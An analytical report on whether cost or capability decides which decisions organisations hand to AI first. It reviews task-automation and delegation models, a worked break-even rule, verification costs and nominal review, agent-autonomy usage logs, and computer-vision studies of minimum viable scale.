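# Does cost or capability decide which decisions AI controls first?

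## What the claim says and what would count against it

An organisation hands a decision to software when it lets the software's output take effect without a person's approval. Banks did this with credit scores long before people used chatbots. Companies now do it with AI agents, which are programs built on language models that can run code, send messages and take other actions. Which decisions will be handed over first is an open question. The more obvious view is that capability sets the order, so AI first controls the decisions it makes best. A competing view is that cost sets the order, so AI first controls the decisions that are cheap to hand over, even if it makes them with only mediocre skill.

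The competing view starts from the puzzle that AI systems with strong test results often get very little authority. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared an outside estimate of one Claude model's ability with logs from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The estimate, from the evaluation group METR, was that the model could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In the logs, the median stretch of work before the agent stopped lasted about 45 seconds, and even the 99.9th percentile was roughly 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the first figure measures task difficulty in human hours and the others measure elapsed time, but it still concludes that users give models less latitude than the models can handle.

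Meanwhile, quite simple systems decide a great deal. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, sells banks a score for each loan applicant. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, the EU's Court of Justice treated the score itself as the decision, although a bank still issued the refusal. The Court relied on the referring German court's description, which said that banks refuse the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. A formula of that kind can decide thousands of applications a day without having any general ability.

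### Doing a task and deciding an outcome

Capability means how well a system performs a task, regardless of cost. Researchers usually measure it with a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of evaluation methods, relays the complaint that existing tests fail to account for differences in what agents cost to run.

Exposure is a looser standard, which a task meets if AI could technically do some or all of it, whatever the price. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) instructs raters to assume optimal deployment and no cost, regulatory or organisational barriers. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) object in *Beyond AI Exposure* that such measures cannot predict the pace of automation because they capture AI's overall potential to affect an area.

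Neither term covers who decides. Suppose a letting agency has more applicants than flats. A program reads each applicant's payslips and references and writes a half-page summary for an agent, who then picks the tenant. At this point the program is only doing a task. The agency then changes one setting, so that every applicant the program scores below 60 is refused by email that evening unless an agent steps in. The software and its accuracy are unchanged, but the program now has decision authority, the power to settle an outcome that takes effect unless someone intervenes. The difference would show if everyone in the office went home early, because the summaries would have no effect until an agent acted on them, while the automatic refusals would still go out and people would lose flats.

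Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* draws a similar line. It exempts a tool used solely to summarise, organise or draft material for human review, and covers a system whose score or recommendation is a more than trivial factor in the outcome. That is a lower bar than decision authority, since a system that only makes recommendations can meet it. Colorado's governor signed the bill in May 2026, and according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), it takes effect on January 1, 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. The distinction is useful but imperfect, because a summary that omits a strong reference can also lead to an applicant's rejection.

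A consequential decision is one that materially affects someone's money, health, liberty, work or safety, or a system many people depend on. Colorado's statutory list is narrower. It covers education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services, but not content moderation or fraud prevention. People whose bank has frozen their account over a fraud alert would probably consider that decision consequential.

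Review is nominal when a person signs off on the machine's decision without examining it enough to change it, as when an employee clicks "confirm" on two hundred refusals in a morning. This report counts a nominally reviewed decision as made by the machine. The Colorado bill defines the opposite, "meaningful human review", as review by a trained person who has authority to override, considers the primary evidence and does not default to the system's output. California's rules set a similar test, as Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* explains. The two kinds of review can look identical from outside. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking how often reviewers reject or correct outputs and how long they spend on each, but warns that a high correction rate does not by itself show good oversight.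 *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that case-by-case approval "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput", that is, when reviewers have many cases to get through.

### Four costs and three versions of the claim

Handing a decision to AI costs more than running the model. Each time the model reads an application, the letting agency pays an inference cost, the price of running a trained model on one task. It also pays an integration cost to connect the model to its forms, records and email and to keep it working there. The integration cost is much the same for fifty applications as for fifty thousand. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* describes this customisation as a main reason why automation lags behind technical progress.

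Verification cost is the cost of checking whether an AI's output is right, for instance by ringing an applicant's employer. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build their theory around this cost because compute gets cheaper and human attention does not. They argue that early commercial AI clustered in chat, images and short pieces of code because people can check those in seconds.

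Finally, error cost is the loss from a wrong decision, but that loss can fall on different people. An agency that turns away a good tenant loses almost nothing, because it lets the flat to the next person in the queue, while the rejected applicant may end up without a home. The deployer, here the agency, decides whether to delegate, so a claim about the order of delegation has to count the deployer's loss. The applicant's loss counts only to the extent that a court, a regulator or bad publicity makes the deployer bear it.

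Lowering one of the last two costs can also raise the other. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), discussing police work, argues that organisations can achieve the promised degree of automation only by relaxing oversight, because real oversight takes up the time the tool was supposed to free. An organisation can therefore make delegation cheap by not checking. It saves the reviewer's wages immediately, but the errors appear later, partly at other people's expense. Catalini and colleagues expect this to make unverified deployment "privately rational" as agents outpace human oversight.

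Depending on which costs one counts, the claim comes in three versions:

- The narrow version holds that inference cost alone, relative to what a person would cost, sets the order in which decisions pass to AI.
- The middle version adds integration cost, spread over the number of cases.
- The broad version also adds verification cost and the deployer's error cost.

Every version of the claim predicts that AI will take over decisions in an order that follows relative cost more closely than capability. To test this, a researcher could rank many kinds of decision by the cost of handing them over relative to the cost of a person deciding, rank them again by capability, and see which ranking better matches the dates when machine output began to settle most cases without effective review. Every version also accepts that a system needs some minimum capability before its output is useful. The dispute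 is about what determines the order once systems have reached that minimum.

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) comes close to the broad version. In its model, a producer gives a task to AI exactly when the full cost of an acceptable result, including retries, review and correction, is no higher than the human cost. But the model treats integration as a separate investment and assumes that both methods deliver the same accepted output. It leaves out the harm to third parties from mistakes that slip past review. It also covers tasks rather than decisions, and the letting agency shows that a firm can automate a task without handing over the decision.

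### How the broad version can become true by definition

A defender of the broad version can make it fit every case by counting any obstacle to automation as a cost. If hospitals refuse to let an excellent diagnostic model discharge patients, the defender can say that the cost of errors was too high. If a bank has employees decide loans that it could automate, the defender can point to the cost of damage to its reputation. Even when a system cannot do the work, the defender can count its failures as a cost.

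Brookings openly treats capability as a matter of cost. It argues that scaling laws, the regularities that link a model's performance to the data and computing power behind it, imply that developers could reach virtually any level of performance "at some price". On this view, if nobody has built a system good enough for some job, the data and compute must cost too much, and nearly all progress in AI is cost-cutting. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that the marginal cost of better performance rises steeply, so a firm may do best to automate part of a task and leave the rest to workers. This is a sensible way to model a firm, but it can't be used to test cost against capability because it counts capability as a cost from the start.

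Economists faced the same problem when they used costs to explain what firms do. Ronald Coase proposed in 1937 that a firm does in-house whatever costs less to organise there than to buy on the market. Williamson (1988), in *The Logic of Economic Organization*, says that this reasoning began as a tautology, and repeats the objection that one can rationalise almost anything by picking suitable transaction costs. By 1977 the appeal to such costs had a "well deserved bad name", a phrase that Tadelis and Williamson (2012), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, quote from a critic. Economists responded by specifying in advance which features make a transaction costly, such as how uncertain it is and how much value its assets lose in any other use, and then deriving predictions that data could contradict. Williamson reports that the evidence has broadly supported the theory, though he is judging his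 own work.

The same method would work for AI. Researchers would have to measure the costs before looking at who got authority. Inference costs would come from price lists, integration costs from budgets, verification costs from the minutes a competent person needs to check the output, and error costs from what the deployer has paid for similar mistakes. A cost that someone identifies only after a firm has declined to give AI a decision does not count. Cost and capability would still overlap, because a more accurate system makes fewer mistakes and so has a lower error cost. The fair test is whether benchmark scores still help predict the order in which AI gains control of decisions after accounting for the measured costs.

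### What the rival explanations expect

Cost has at least four competitors, and they differ about timing as well as order.

| Predictor | Decisions that go over first | When handovers happen |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Those cheapest to hand over, relative to a person deciding | After prices fall, or after a vendor takes on the integration |
| Capability | Those on which systems score best | Soon after a stronger model comes out |
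| Legal permission | Those that no rule reserves for a person | When a law takes effect or lapses |
| Access to data | Those whose records are already digital and in one place | After an organisation puts its records in order |
| Willingness to delegate | Those whose owners have used the tools longest | Gradually, as experience builds up |

Each rival has some evidence behind it. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) found that the tasks businesses most often gave to Claude tended to cost more than the rarer ones, and concluded that capabilities seem to matter more than cost. They also found that sophisticated uses depend on giving the model the right context, which for some firms means expensive work on their data.

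*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) grades an agent separately on what it can do and on how much autonomy an organisation allows it. The first grade informs the second but does not determine it. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) similarly argue that a developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, and can let a weak one run alone on simple, well-defined work.

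The best evidence for willingness is in Anthropic's logs. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without approving its actions about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions they did so over 40% of the time. The longest unattended runs also lengthened smoothly across model releases, whereas capability alone should have produced jumps.

The rival explanations overlap with cost. If a firm can pay to put its records in order, that work is an integration cost. Data is a separate barrier only if someone else controls the records or the law forbids their use. Cost is also part of the legal rule in Colorado's bill, under which a person who suffers an adverse outcome can get human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

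### What would refute each version

The narrow version of the claim, that the ratio of inference cost to wages sets the order, is the easiest to refute. It would be wrong if two decisions had the same ratio but one passed to machines years before the other, or if model prices fell steeply and no wave of handovers followed. The finding from Appel and colleagues falls short of refuting it, because a task that costs more to run may also replace more expensive labour. Sending a model a task also differs from letting it decide.

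A test of the middle version should look at places where the software is already installed. Suppose a retailer's system can settle refunds and account closures at the same price per case, but the retailer lets it settle only refunds. Integration cannot explain the difference. The Claude Code figures are roughly similar, because users give the same product very different latitude depending on their experience. These figures count against the middle version, at least within programming. They are not decisive, because the product requires manual approval by default and some of the rise in latitude may just be people changing that setting.

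The broad version would fail if benchmark scores still predicted the order in which decisions were handed to AI, even with all four costs measured beforehand. It would also fail if organisations commonly kept decisions for years when delegating them would clearly save money, or commonly delegated at an expected loss because competitors were delegating. If many decisions were handed over on the day a law changed, while the measured costs stayed the same, that would point to permission rather than cost as the deciding factor. The behaviour of one unusual firm would neither confirm nor refute the claim.

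The available evidence is uneven. Economic models can show what order would follow from given costs, but not whether firms behave that way. Computer-vision studies estimate integration costs, but they show where automation would be profitable rather than what firms did. Comparisons of agents' running costs with human wages bear mainly on the narrow version of the claim. Usage records and company surveys capture real behaviour but can miss human oversight. Anthropic notes that an agent that looks autonomous in its data may have its work reviewed later by a person the data doesn't show. Deployment histories, including those from insurance and public benefits, come closest to showing authority pass from people to automated systems. Many become public through lawsuits and inquiries, so they probably overrepresent the systems that went wrong.

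## What economic models of delegation predict

Economists had a theory of when machines replace workers before AI agents arrived. It treats production as a collection of tasks and assumes that a firm gives each task to a worker or a machine, whichever does it more cheaply. Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, studied inventions that save labour but require more capital. In his model, producers adopt such an invention only where wages are high enough to justify it, so highly productive countries mechanise while others go on employing people, even though the same invention is available to both.

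*The Race Between Machine and Man* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2016) generalizes Zeira's model. Tasks run from simple to complex, and machines can do only those below a technical limit. Whether a firm uses a machine for one of those tasks depends on the price of capital relative to wages. People have their greatest advantage in complex tasks, so automation starts with the simplest ones. It stops at the technical limit or at the point where a worker becomes cheaper, whichever comes first.

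This model is consistent with both views of AI delegation. If the technical limit comes first, firms automate each task as soon as a machine can do it. If the price limit comes first, making machines more capable doesn't lead to more automation until machines get cheaper or wages rise. We cannot tell from the theory alone which limit applies to AI.

The two limits also affect each other. In the full version of the model, firms direct research towards automation when it is profitable, so prices influence which capabilities get built. Wages also respond to automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that a wave of automation lowers the cost of producing with labour, which discourages the next wave. Forecasts that compare next year's AI prices with this year's wages will therefore tend to predict too many handovers.

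### Who holds the authority

Task models describe who does the work, but a firm can automate work without giving up the decision. To analyse who decides, economists use the distinction Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew in 1997 between formal and real authority. Formal authority is the right to decide. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) summarises real authority as depending on who has the information and the practical ability to shape the decision.

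Suppose a bank requires a credit manager to approve every loan. She has formal authority, but if she sees only a score and has no time to open the file, real authority lies with the scoring system. The bank may never have chosen this arrangement. Under the theory, review can therefore be nominal even when staff are conscientious, because the reviewer has less information about the case than the system does.

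Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans asked in 2020 who should have the right to make a decision that either a person or an AI could make. Their answer depends on the person's motivation, because someone who expects the AI to decide has less reason to find out about the case and may "fall asleep at the wheel", as Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) put it. According to Catalini and colleagues, the model implies that an organisation may do best to leave the decision with a person even when the AI predicts better, and may even do best to hold back investment in the AI's reliability.

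This fits poorly with the capability view, since the better predictor doesn't get the decision. It also fits poorly with the cost view, because the loss consists of information that nobody gathered, and a firm would struggle to estimate that loss in advance.

### A break-even rule

The costs of delegation fit into one inequality. Leaving aside the effect on people's motivation, a firm saves money by letting the machine decide when

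F/N + c + qv + e_M L < h + e_H L

The left side is the cost of a machine decision. The firm spreads F, the fixed cost of integrating the system, over N decisions. The inference cost is c. People review a share q of the decisions, at a cost of v per review. The machine's error rate is e_M, and L is what the firm itself loses from each error. On the right side, h is the cost of having a person decide and e_H is that person's error rate.

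The figures below are invented. Integrating the AI costs $2 million, each run costs 2 cents, and a person costs $8 per decision. The AI errs 5% of the time and the person 2%. Nobody reviews the AI's decisions except in the last row.

| Situation | Decisions (N) | Loss per error (L) | Machine, per decision | Person, per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many decisions, cheap errors | 5 million | $5 | $0.67 | $8.10 |
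| Few decisions, cheap errors | 5,000 | $5 | $400.27 | $8.10 |
| Many decisions, costly errors | 5 million | $500 | $25.42 | $18.00 |
| The same, with a machine that errs 3% of the time | 5 million | $500 | $15.42 | $18.00 |
| Many decisions, cheap errors, a $6 review of each | 5 million | $5 | $6.67 | $8.10 |

Inference costs a quarter of one per cent of what the person costs in every row, yet the person is cheaper overall in two rows and the machine in three. The narrow version of the cost claim, based only on that ratio, would predict the same result in every row. Even if inference cost fifty times as much, a dollar per decision, the cheaper option in each row would not change.

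Volume explains the second row. With errors at $5 each, the machine becomes cheaper than the person at about 255,000 decisions. This is the machine's minimum viable scale, a measure that Svanberg and colleagues estimated for computer vision. A small firm may never make that many decisions, but a vendor can reach that scale by selling one system to a hundred small firms.

Capability matters more in the rows where errors are costly. Cutting the machine's error rate by one percentage point saves 5 cents per decision when an error costs $5, and $5 per decision when an error costs $500. In the third row, the machine stays more expensive than the person until its error rate falls to about 3.5%. In the first row, by these figures, even a machine that got every decision wrong would cost $5.42 per decision, which is less than the person. No firm could run that way for long, because customers would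 leave and the loss per error would climb. But a firm that loses little from its mistakes can tolerate a very inaccurate system.

So the rule supports each side of the debate only in part. It predicts that volume and labour cost determine which decisions AI controls first where errors do the deployer little harm, and that accuracy matters more as errors become more harmful. Benchmark scores should therefore be good predictors of AI's authority in some fields and nearly useless in others.

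### Why review tends to become nominal

In the first row, the machine saves the firm $7.43 per decision. Having someone review every case at $6 cuts the saving to $1.43, before counting the errors that reviewers catch. A reviewer who catches four errors in five saves the firm just 20 cents per case. With those figures, review pays for itself only when an error costs the firm more than $150.

Below that level, a firm that must have a person approve each decision has a reason to spend as little as possible on the approval. If an employee clicks "confirm" after a few seconds, at a cost of 10 cents, the total comes to 77 cents and the firm keeps most of the saving. The rule therefore predicts nominal review wherever a firm must get a sign-off but loses little from a mistake.

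When errors cost $500, the incentive reverses. If reviewers again catch four errors in five and correcting them costs nothing extra, the machine with full review costs $11.42 per decision, compared with $25.42 for the machine alone and $18 for the person alone. The cheapest arrangement is for the machine to prepare each case and a person to decide it. This is partial automation, in which the machine does most of the work but has no decision authority. A study that counted automated tasks would wrongly record it as a handover of decisions to the machine.

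The rule leaves out correlated mistakes and timing, both of which matter to firms. It multiplies the error rate by an average loss, as though mistakes were independent. People do tend to make scattered mistakes, but a fault in one program can repeat the same mistake in thousands of cases before anyone notices, and a firm may fear that more than its average cost suggests. The rule also considers only a single moment, while a firm that expects integration to cost half as much next year may wait, even if delegation would already save money.

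### When checking costs more than doing

The break-even rule takes the cost of a review as given. Catalini and colleagues try to explain what determines that cost and why it may not fall as AI becomes cheaper to run.

In one economic model of delegation, each task has two costs. The cost to automate rises with the task's complexity and falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost to verify is the checker's wage multiplied by the time until the outcome is known, divided by the checker's experience. A compiler shows a programming error in milliseconds, while a venture capital investment may take years to fail. Experience lowers the cost to verify because an experienced checker can anticipate a bad outcome without waiting for it.

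Tasks are then sorted by two cut-offs. A firm automates a task when the machine costs less than the wage. It can afford to check the work when verification costs less than a set budget, which is the most that checking is worth to the firm.

| | Checking is affordable | Checking is unaffordable |
|---|---|---|
| Machine costs less than the wage | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Machine costs more than the wage | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

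Cheaper computing moves tasks from the bottom row to the top, where they are cheap to automate. A loss of human experience moves them from left to right, where checking the work is unaffordable. Catalini and colleagues worry about the top right zone, where firms save money by deploying agents but nobody can afford to check whether the agents are doing what they should.

A task's difficulty does not determine how easy its result is to check. Mathematical proofs and the folded shapes of proteins can be extremely hard to find but easy to check. Corporate strategy is hard to check because an agent can produce a persuasive plan and good quarterly figures while the damage stays hidden for years. Catalini and colleagues warn that such work is more likely to be "dangerously easy to fake" than to resist automation.

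These models predict that the risky zone will grow, partly because computing expands faster than human attention. A firm whose staff can review 50,000 cases a year can check every case when it handles 50,000, but only 1% of them when it handles five million. Firms then rely on samples and automated tests.

The supply of good checkers may also shrink. In the model, people gain experience by doing routine work or practising in simulations, and they lose it at a steady rate. If automation halves the time that juniors spend on practice, experience eventually halves and each check costs twice as much at the same wage. Catalini and colleagues cite a finding by Erik Brynjolfsson and others that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% in relative terms in occupations exposed to AI. That supports the idea that automation reduces the number of juniors, but it doesn't show that anyone has become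 worse at checking.

Hiring better experts may not make checking cheaper, because their pay can rise faster than their speed. If an expert with four times the experience checks work four times as fast but earns eight times as much, each check costs twice as much.

Much of this follows from the model's assumptions. If computing power can grow without limit while verification depends on scarce human experience, the gap between them has to widen eventually. The assumption most open to doubt is that AI cannot do the checking. Catalini and colleagues argue that an AI checker shares blind spots with the AI it checks, so its approval creates false confidence. They model this as a penalty, which they assume is large but do not estimate. If separately built checkers caught most errors, verification would get cheaper along with computing, and the risky zone would shrink.

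The formula's treatment of time is also debatable. It bases the cost of checking on how long a mistake could stay hidden, on the grounds that the checker remains responsible throughout. That is a sensible way to price insurance, but it probably overstates the cost of checking a file carefully. A loan officer may need an hour to check a mortgage file, although the borrower might default five years later.

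The condition for automating a task also leaves out the deployer's loss from errors, because it compares the machine's cost only with the wage. In the worked example with $500 errors, the unreviewed machine costs more than the person, so a firm that bears those losses would not use it. Deployers will automate many tasks in the risky zone only if they escape much of the damage. Catalini and colleagues accept this elsewhere in the paper, where each deployer bears only a fraction of the harm it causes. As that fraction approaches zero, so does the effort deployers put into verification. Stricter liability raises the amount a firm will spend on checking.

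Whether a firm can pass on liability also matters. In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) argue that a firm will buy an AI capability from outside as a component when its output is cheap to verify and another organisation can take responsibility for it. Otherwise the firm will keep control of the evidence, review and sign-off, even if the software is easy to connect. For example, a company might use an outside agent to extract data from documents but keep the audit sign-off in-house. If they are right, cheaper integration will shift a lot of work without shifting responsibility for it. The paper offers seven propositions and some illustrations, but no data. Its theory is also about which organisation is responsible for a decision, and that organisation could still let a machine make it.

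### Why the models predict abrupt handovers

Banerjee and colleagues derive a rule close to the break-even inequality. They add a risk charge to the cost of each worker and each AI agent. The AI's charge covers unreliable output, legal exposure and damage to reputation. They show that moving a task from a worker to the AI lowers the total exactly when the AI's cost plus its risk charge is less than the worker's. They also spread a fixed development cost over the number of deployments, as the break-even rule does.

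Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that the rule holds for any cost values. It is closer to arithmetic than to a finding, because moving work to whatever is cheaper always lowers the bill. The result depends entirely on the risk charge, which they treat as an input, so the rule provides no test unless someone measures that charge in advance. They also say that theirs is not a theory of authority transfer.

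The model predicts an abrupt switch from people to AI. Total cost is a linear function of the share of work each agent gets, so the cheapest agent should get all of it. If an AI costs $8.01 per case and a person costs $8, the person does everything. If the AI's price then drops two cents to $7.99, the AI does everything. Banerjee and colleagues note that the switch is abrupt because costs are linear, and that curved costs or extra constraints could make it gradual.

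In Banerjee and colleagues' model of hierarchy, a human manager costs more at each step up the organisation, so the incentive to substitute AI is strongest at the top. On wages alone, AI should take over the chief executive's decisions first, which is a weakness of the simplest cost arguments. Banerjee and colleagues avoid that conclusion by adding a separate factor for how feasible substitution is at each level. Middle managers are the most exposed only if the two factors cross in a particular way, which the paper assumes. The break-even rule explains more simply why executives' decisions would not go first, since executives make few decisions and their errors cost the firm a great deal.

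*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models the individual worker, rather than the firm, as deciding how much of a task to give to AI and how carefully to check the result. Workers and employers both care about success, failure and effort, but weigh them differently. Again, the worker's payoff changes linearly with the share delegated, so the best choice is to delegate all of the task or none of it. Workers either do the task by hand, delegate it and check the output, or delegate it without checking.

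Under the paper's default settings, delegation can leave the employer worse off. A worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 units more to the worker than failure, so delegating lowers the worker's expected payoff by 1.4 units, before counting the effort saved. A worker who is poor at spotting AI errors and gains nothing by trying will therefore delegate everything once doing the task personally takes more than 1.4 units of effort. The employer has 26 units at stake and bears only 30% of the worker's effort, so it ends up about 2.2 units worse off at the point where the worker switches.

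A better AI can leave the employer worse off. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, the switching point falls to 0.7 units of effort. A worker who needs 1 unit to do the task used to do it by hand and now delegates it unchecked. The employer loses a full unit because the AI, though improved, still does worse than the worker. Capability drives the handover here, but the handover happens before the AI makes better decisions than the worker, and the employer's formal rules may not have changed.

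Huang and colleagues trace the abruptness to the same cause as in the other model. When they add a cost that rises ever more steeply with the amount delegated, some workers delegate only part of a task and the transition becomes smooth. The mismatch between worker and employer remains after this change and several others, including letting tasks vary in difficulty.

To show how real data could supply the model's inputs, Huang and colleagues use records of clinicians reading chest X-rays with and without AI. They take one clinician as an example and count a reading as successful only when all 14 findings match the experts' labels. Out of 38 cases, the clinician alone succeeded on 17, the AI alone on 14, and the clinician with AI on 15. Using the AI cut the average time per case by about a third. From these results, Huang and colleagues infer that the clinician detected only 9% of the AI's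 errors. The pattern matches the theory, but the clinician's results with and without AI differ by only two cases. They present the exercise as a way to match data to the model's quantities and do not claim to have validated the model.

### Predictions that data could contradict

Some of these predictions can be tested, but others only restate the models' assumptions. For example, no observation could refute the claim that moving work to a cheaper agent saves money, or that a fixed amount of human attention covers a shrinking share of a growing workload.

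The effect of volume is the easiest to examine. Suppose two kinds of decision have similar accuracy, wages and error costs, but organisations face one a thousand times as often as the other. Machines should take over the frequent one first, and the gap in timing should narrow once vendors begin to spread integration costs across customers. If machines took over rare decisions just as early, the break-even rule would be wrong about fixed costs.

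Court rulings on liability offer a sharper test, because they can immediately change how much a firm loses per error without changing the software. The broad version of the cost claim predicts that firms would then return some decisions to people or start reviewing them properly. If capability sets the order, the ruling should have neither effect. The test works only if the ruling changes who pays for mistakes and does not ban automated decisions.

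The effect of verification cost is harder to isolate. The theory predicts that decisions with quick, clear feedback pass to AI before those with slow feedback. But quick feedback also helps developers train and test their systems, so AI tends to be more capable at tasks that are easy to check. If these tasks pass to AI early, either verification cost or capability could explain it. To distinguish between them, researchers would need cases where high capability doesn't coincide with easy checking, such as a field where AI is highly accurate but nobody can confirm that for years.

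Testing for abrupt switches requires records from individual workers or firms. An industry average can change smoothly even if every firm switches overnight, because firms reach their thresholds at different times. For instance, the gradual rise in unapproved sessions among Claude Code users could come from many people who each changed their habits in a single day.

An experiment could test the prediction about over-delegation. Researchers would randomly assign employees a weaker or a stronger AI, both less accurate than the employees, and record how often each person checks its work. Huang and colleagues predict that the stronger AI would lead more people who are bad at spotting its errors to stop doing the task themselves, and that their results would get worse. If those employees kept doing the task themselves, or if their results improved, the model's account of how workers give up decisions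 would be wrong.

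## Computer-vision studies: what it costs to replace a person on a task

Economists first had good numbers for applying the break-even rule in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, because researchers had already measured how much data and computing power a vision system needs to reach a given accuracy. Svanberg and colleagues used those measurements to estimate what a system would cost before anyone built it. Their 2024 study was the first to link the tasks people do to the accuracy each task requires and to whether an employer would save money by automating it.

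### Pricing a task

The researchers started from O\*NET, a US government database of 1,016 occupations and about 19,000 tasks, and split the tasks into smaller activities. They sorted these by hand and identified 420 vision tasks, such as inspecting goods for defects or examining medical scans. Of these, 414 occur in American businesses outside farming. They left out driving and flying, which need much more than vision, and work where the standard changes each time, such as checking how a production's costumes look under the stage lights.

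Next they surveyed people who knew the jobs and asked how often a worker could get the task wrong before an employer would give it to someone else. The average answer was about 8%. This permitted error rate determines how many labelled examples the system must learn from. By the study's formula, halving the rate multiplies the number of examples by roughly 300. An example costs nothing if the employer already stores both the image and the outcome, but it can cost about $20 if someone has to buy special equipment or pay a professional to label it.

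In this model, an employer makes the system more accurate by paying for more examples. The other costs are computing and engineering. Computing is cheap, at $0.34 for an hour on a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models. Engineering costs $1,765,000 to build the system, most of which pays six IBM engineers for six months, and $242,840 a year to maintain it. The engineering cost is one of the most influential numbers in the study but also one of the weakest, because Svanberg and colleagues took both figures from a single IBM project and applied them to every task. That project forecast demand from past data and did not involve images.

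### Minimum viable scale at a bakery

Svanberg and colleagues illustrate the comparison with a bakery that employs five bakers at $48,000 each. Checking whether ingredients have spoiled makes up about 6% of a baker's duties, so a camera and a trained model could save the bakery about $14,000 a year. Maintaining the system would cost about seventeen times that, not counting the cost of building it.

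Running the model would cost almost nothing. The study assumes an hour of GPU time for every hour of labour replaced, a deliberate overestimate, since one such GPU could classify about 50 million images in an hour. Even at that rate, the bakery would pay about $240 a year.

Over the study's expected system life of five years, and at its 5% discount rate, the engineering costs about $630,000 a year. Each baker's share of the task is worth $2,880 a year in wages. The system would therefore pay for its engineering only in a firm with about 220 bakers, or about 150 if the savings include benefits as well as wages. This minimum viable scale excludes the cost of data. The camera would recognise mouldy flour equally well in a smaller firm.

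### Why most vision tasks stay with people

The study's main result comes from repeating this calculation for every task and size of firm. Among American jobs outside farming, 36% include at least one task that computer vision could do, but only 8% include one that the employer would save money by automating. Vision tasks account for 1.6% of all pay, and the ones worth automating account for 0.4%, which is 23% of the pay for vision tasks when calculated from unrounded figures.

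Svanberg and colleagues varied their inputs. Cloud prices had little effect. Engineering costs, data costs and the required accuracy mattered more, but changing any one of them raised the share to 33% at most, even with engineering at a fifth of the original cost. For a typical task, the accuracy test raises the permitted error rate from 8% to about 15%, which by the study's formula cuts the number of examples needed more than two-hundredfold. At least two thirds of the exposed pay would still go to people, so data costs explain little of why people would keep the work.

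The study's most generous case, "bare-bones", assumes that data and computing are free and that two engineers build the system part-time. Building it costs $165,000, and maintaining it, with a little expert help, costs $122,840 a year. Even then, only 49% of exposed pay is worth automating. The rest stays with people because too few workers in any one firm do the same task. At these costs, the ingredient checker would still need a firm with about 55 bakers to be worthwhile.

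Few firms are large enough to justify automating many of their vision tasks. The median American employee works in a firm where almost none of these tasks are worth automating. Even a firm with 5,000 employees, which is larger than 99.9% of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. The most a firm could profitably spend on a system ranges from under $1,000 for some tasks to at least $100 million for others. Because this range is so wide, costs must fall by the same percentage for each percentage point added to the share of tasks worth automating.

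### Sharing one system among many firms

A vendor can combine work that is scattered across firms by selling them the same system. Svanberg and colleagues estimate that if one system did each task for the whole country, tasks accounting for 88% of exposed pay would be worth automating, even with no improvement in the software's capability. Most of that gain would come from firms sharing a system within their own industry.

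They doubted that this would happen quickly. A system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find tumours in ultrasound scans. Selling to thousands of firms is slow, and salespeople close only 20% of large software deals, according to a figure the study cites. Firms may also refuse to share the images the vendor needs for training. In the study's simulation, substantial automation arrives within a decade if deployments grow by 20% a year, but reaching the full potential takes several decades if they grow by 5% a year.

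Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has already left this market. It used to rent out Lookout for Vision, a service that found defects in photographs of products. AWS's *Services in Full Shutdown* lists the closing date as October 31, 2025, but gives no reason. Customers may have been too scattered, or better tools may have replaced the service.

Svanberg and colleagues expected falling prices to spread automation further than shared services would. If the whole cost of a system halved every year, about half of vision work would be worth automating at firm level by 2026. If it fell by 10% a year, the share would still be below half in 2042. They estimated that computing prices fall by 22% a year, but cheaper computing does little for a firm whose main expense is engineers, and the cost that falls most slowly limits how fast automation spreads. Brookings therefore predicted a burst of automation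 where it already pays, followed by a slow spread as costs fall and services grow.

### Letting the firm choose the accuracy

In the 2024 study, a firm can either buy a system as accurate as its workers or leave the task to them. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), which four of the five original researchers also worked on, adds the options in between. A firm can buy a moderately accurate system and have people finish the job, and it chooses the accuracy that minimizes total cost.

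To price those options, the researchers had to know how much labour an imperfect system saves. They measure work by how much uncertainty it removes. Suppose a biologist has to identify an animal as one of 256 equally likely species. Each yes-or-no question can halve the list, so she needs eight questions. If a vision system narrows the list to four species, she needs only two. The system has replaced six of the eight questions, so the researchers assume it saves 75% of her time.

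In general, the share of labour saved is

r = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_required)

where H_task is the uncertainty at the start, H_AI is what remains after the system has looked, and H_required is what remains when a person does the job to the usual standard. When H_AI falls to H_required, r equals 1 and the system has replaced the person on the visual part of the task.

The researchers then trained a vision model in 80 configurations, varying the amount of data, the length of training, the size of the model and the number of categories. With two categories, a small training budget saved 80% of the labour and a larger one saved 91%. With 500 categories, the same budgets saved 35% and 75%. Because of these diminishing returns, a firm often does best to automate only part of a task.

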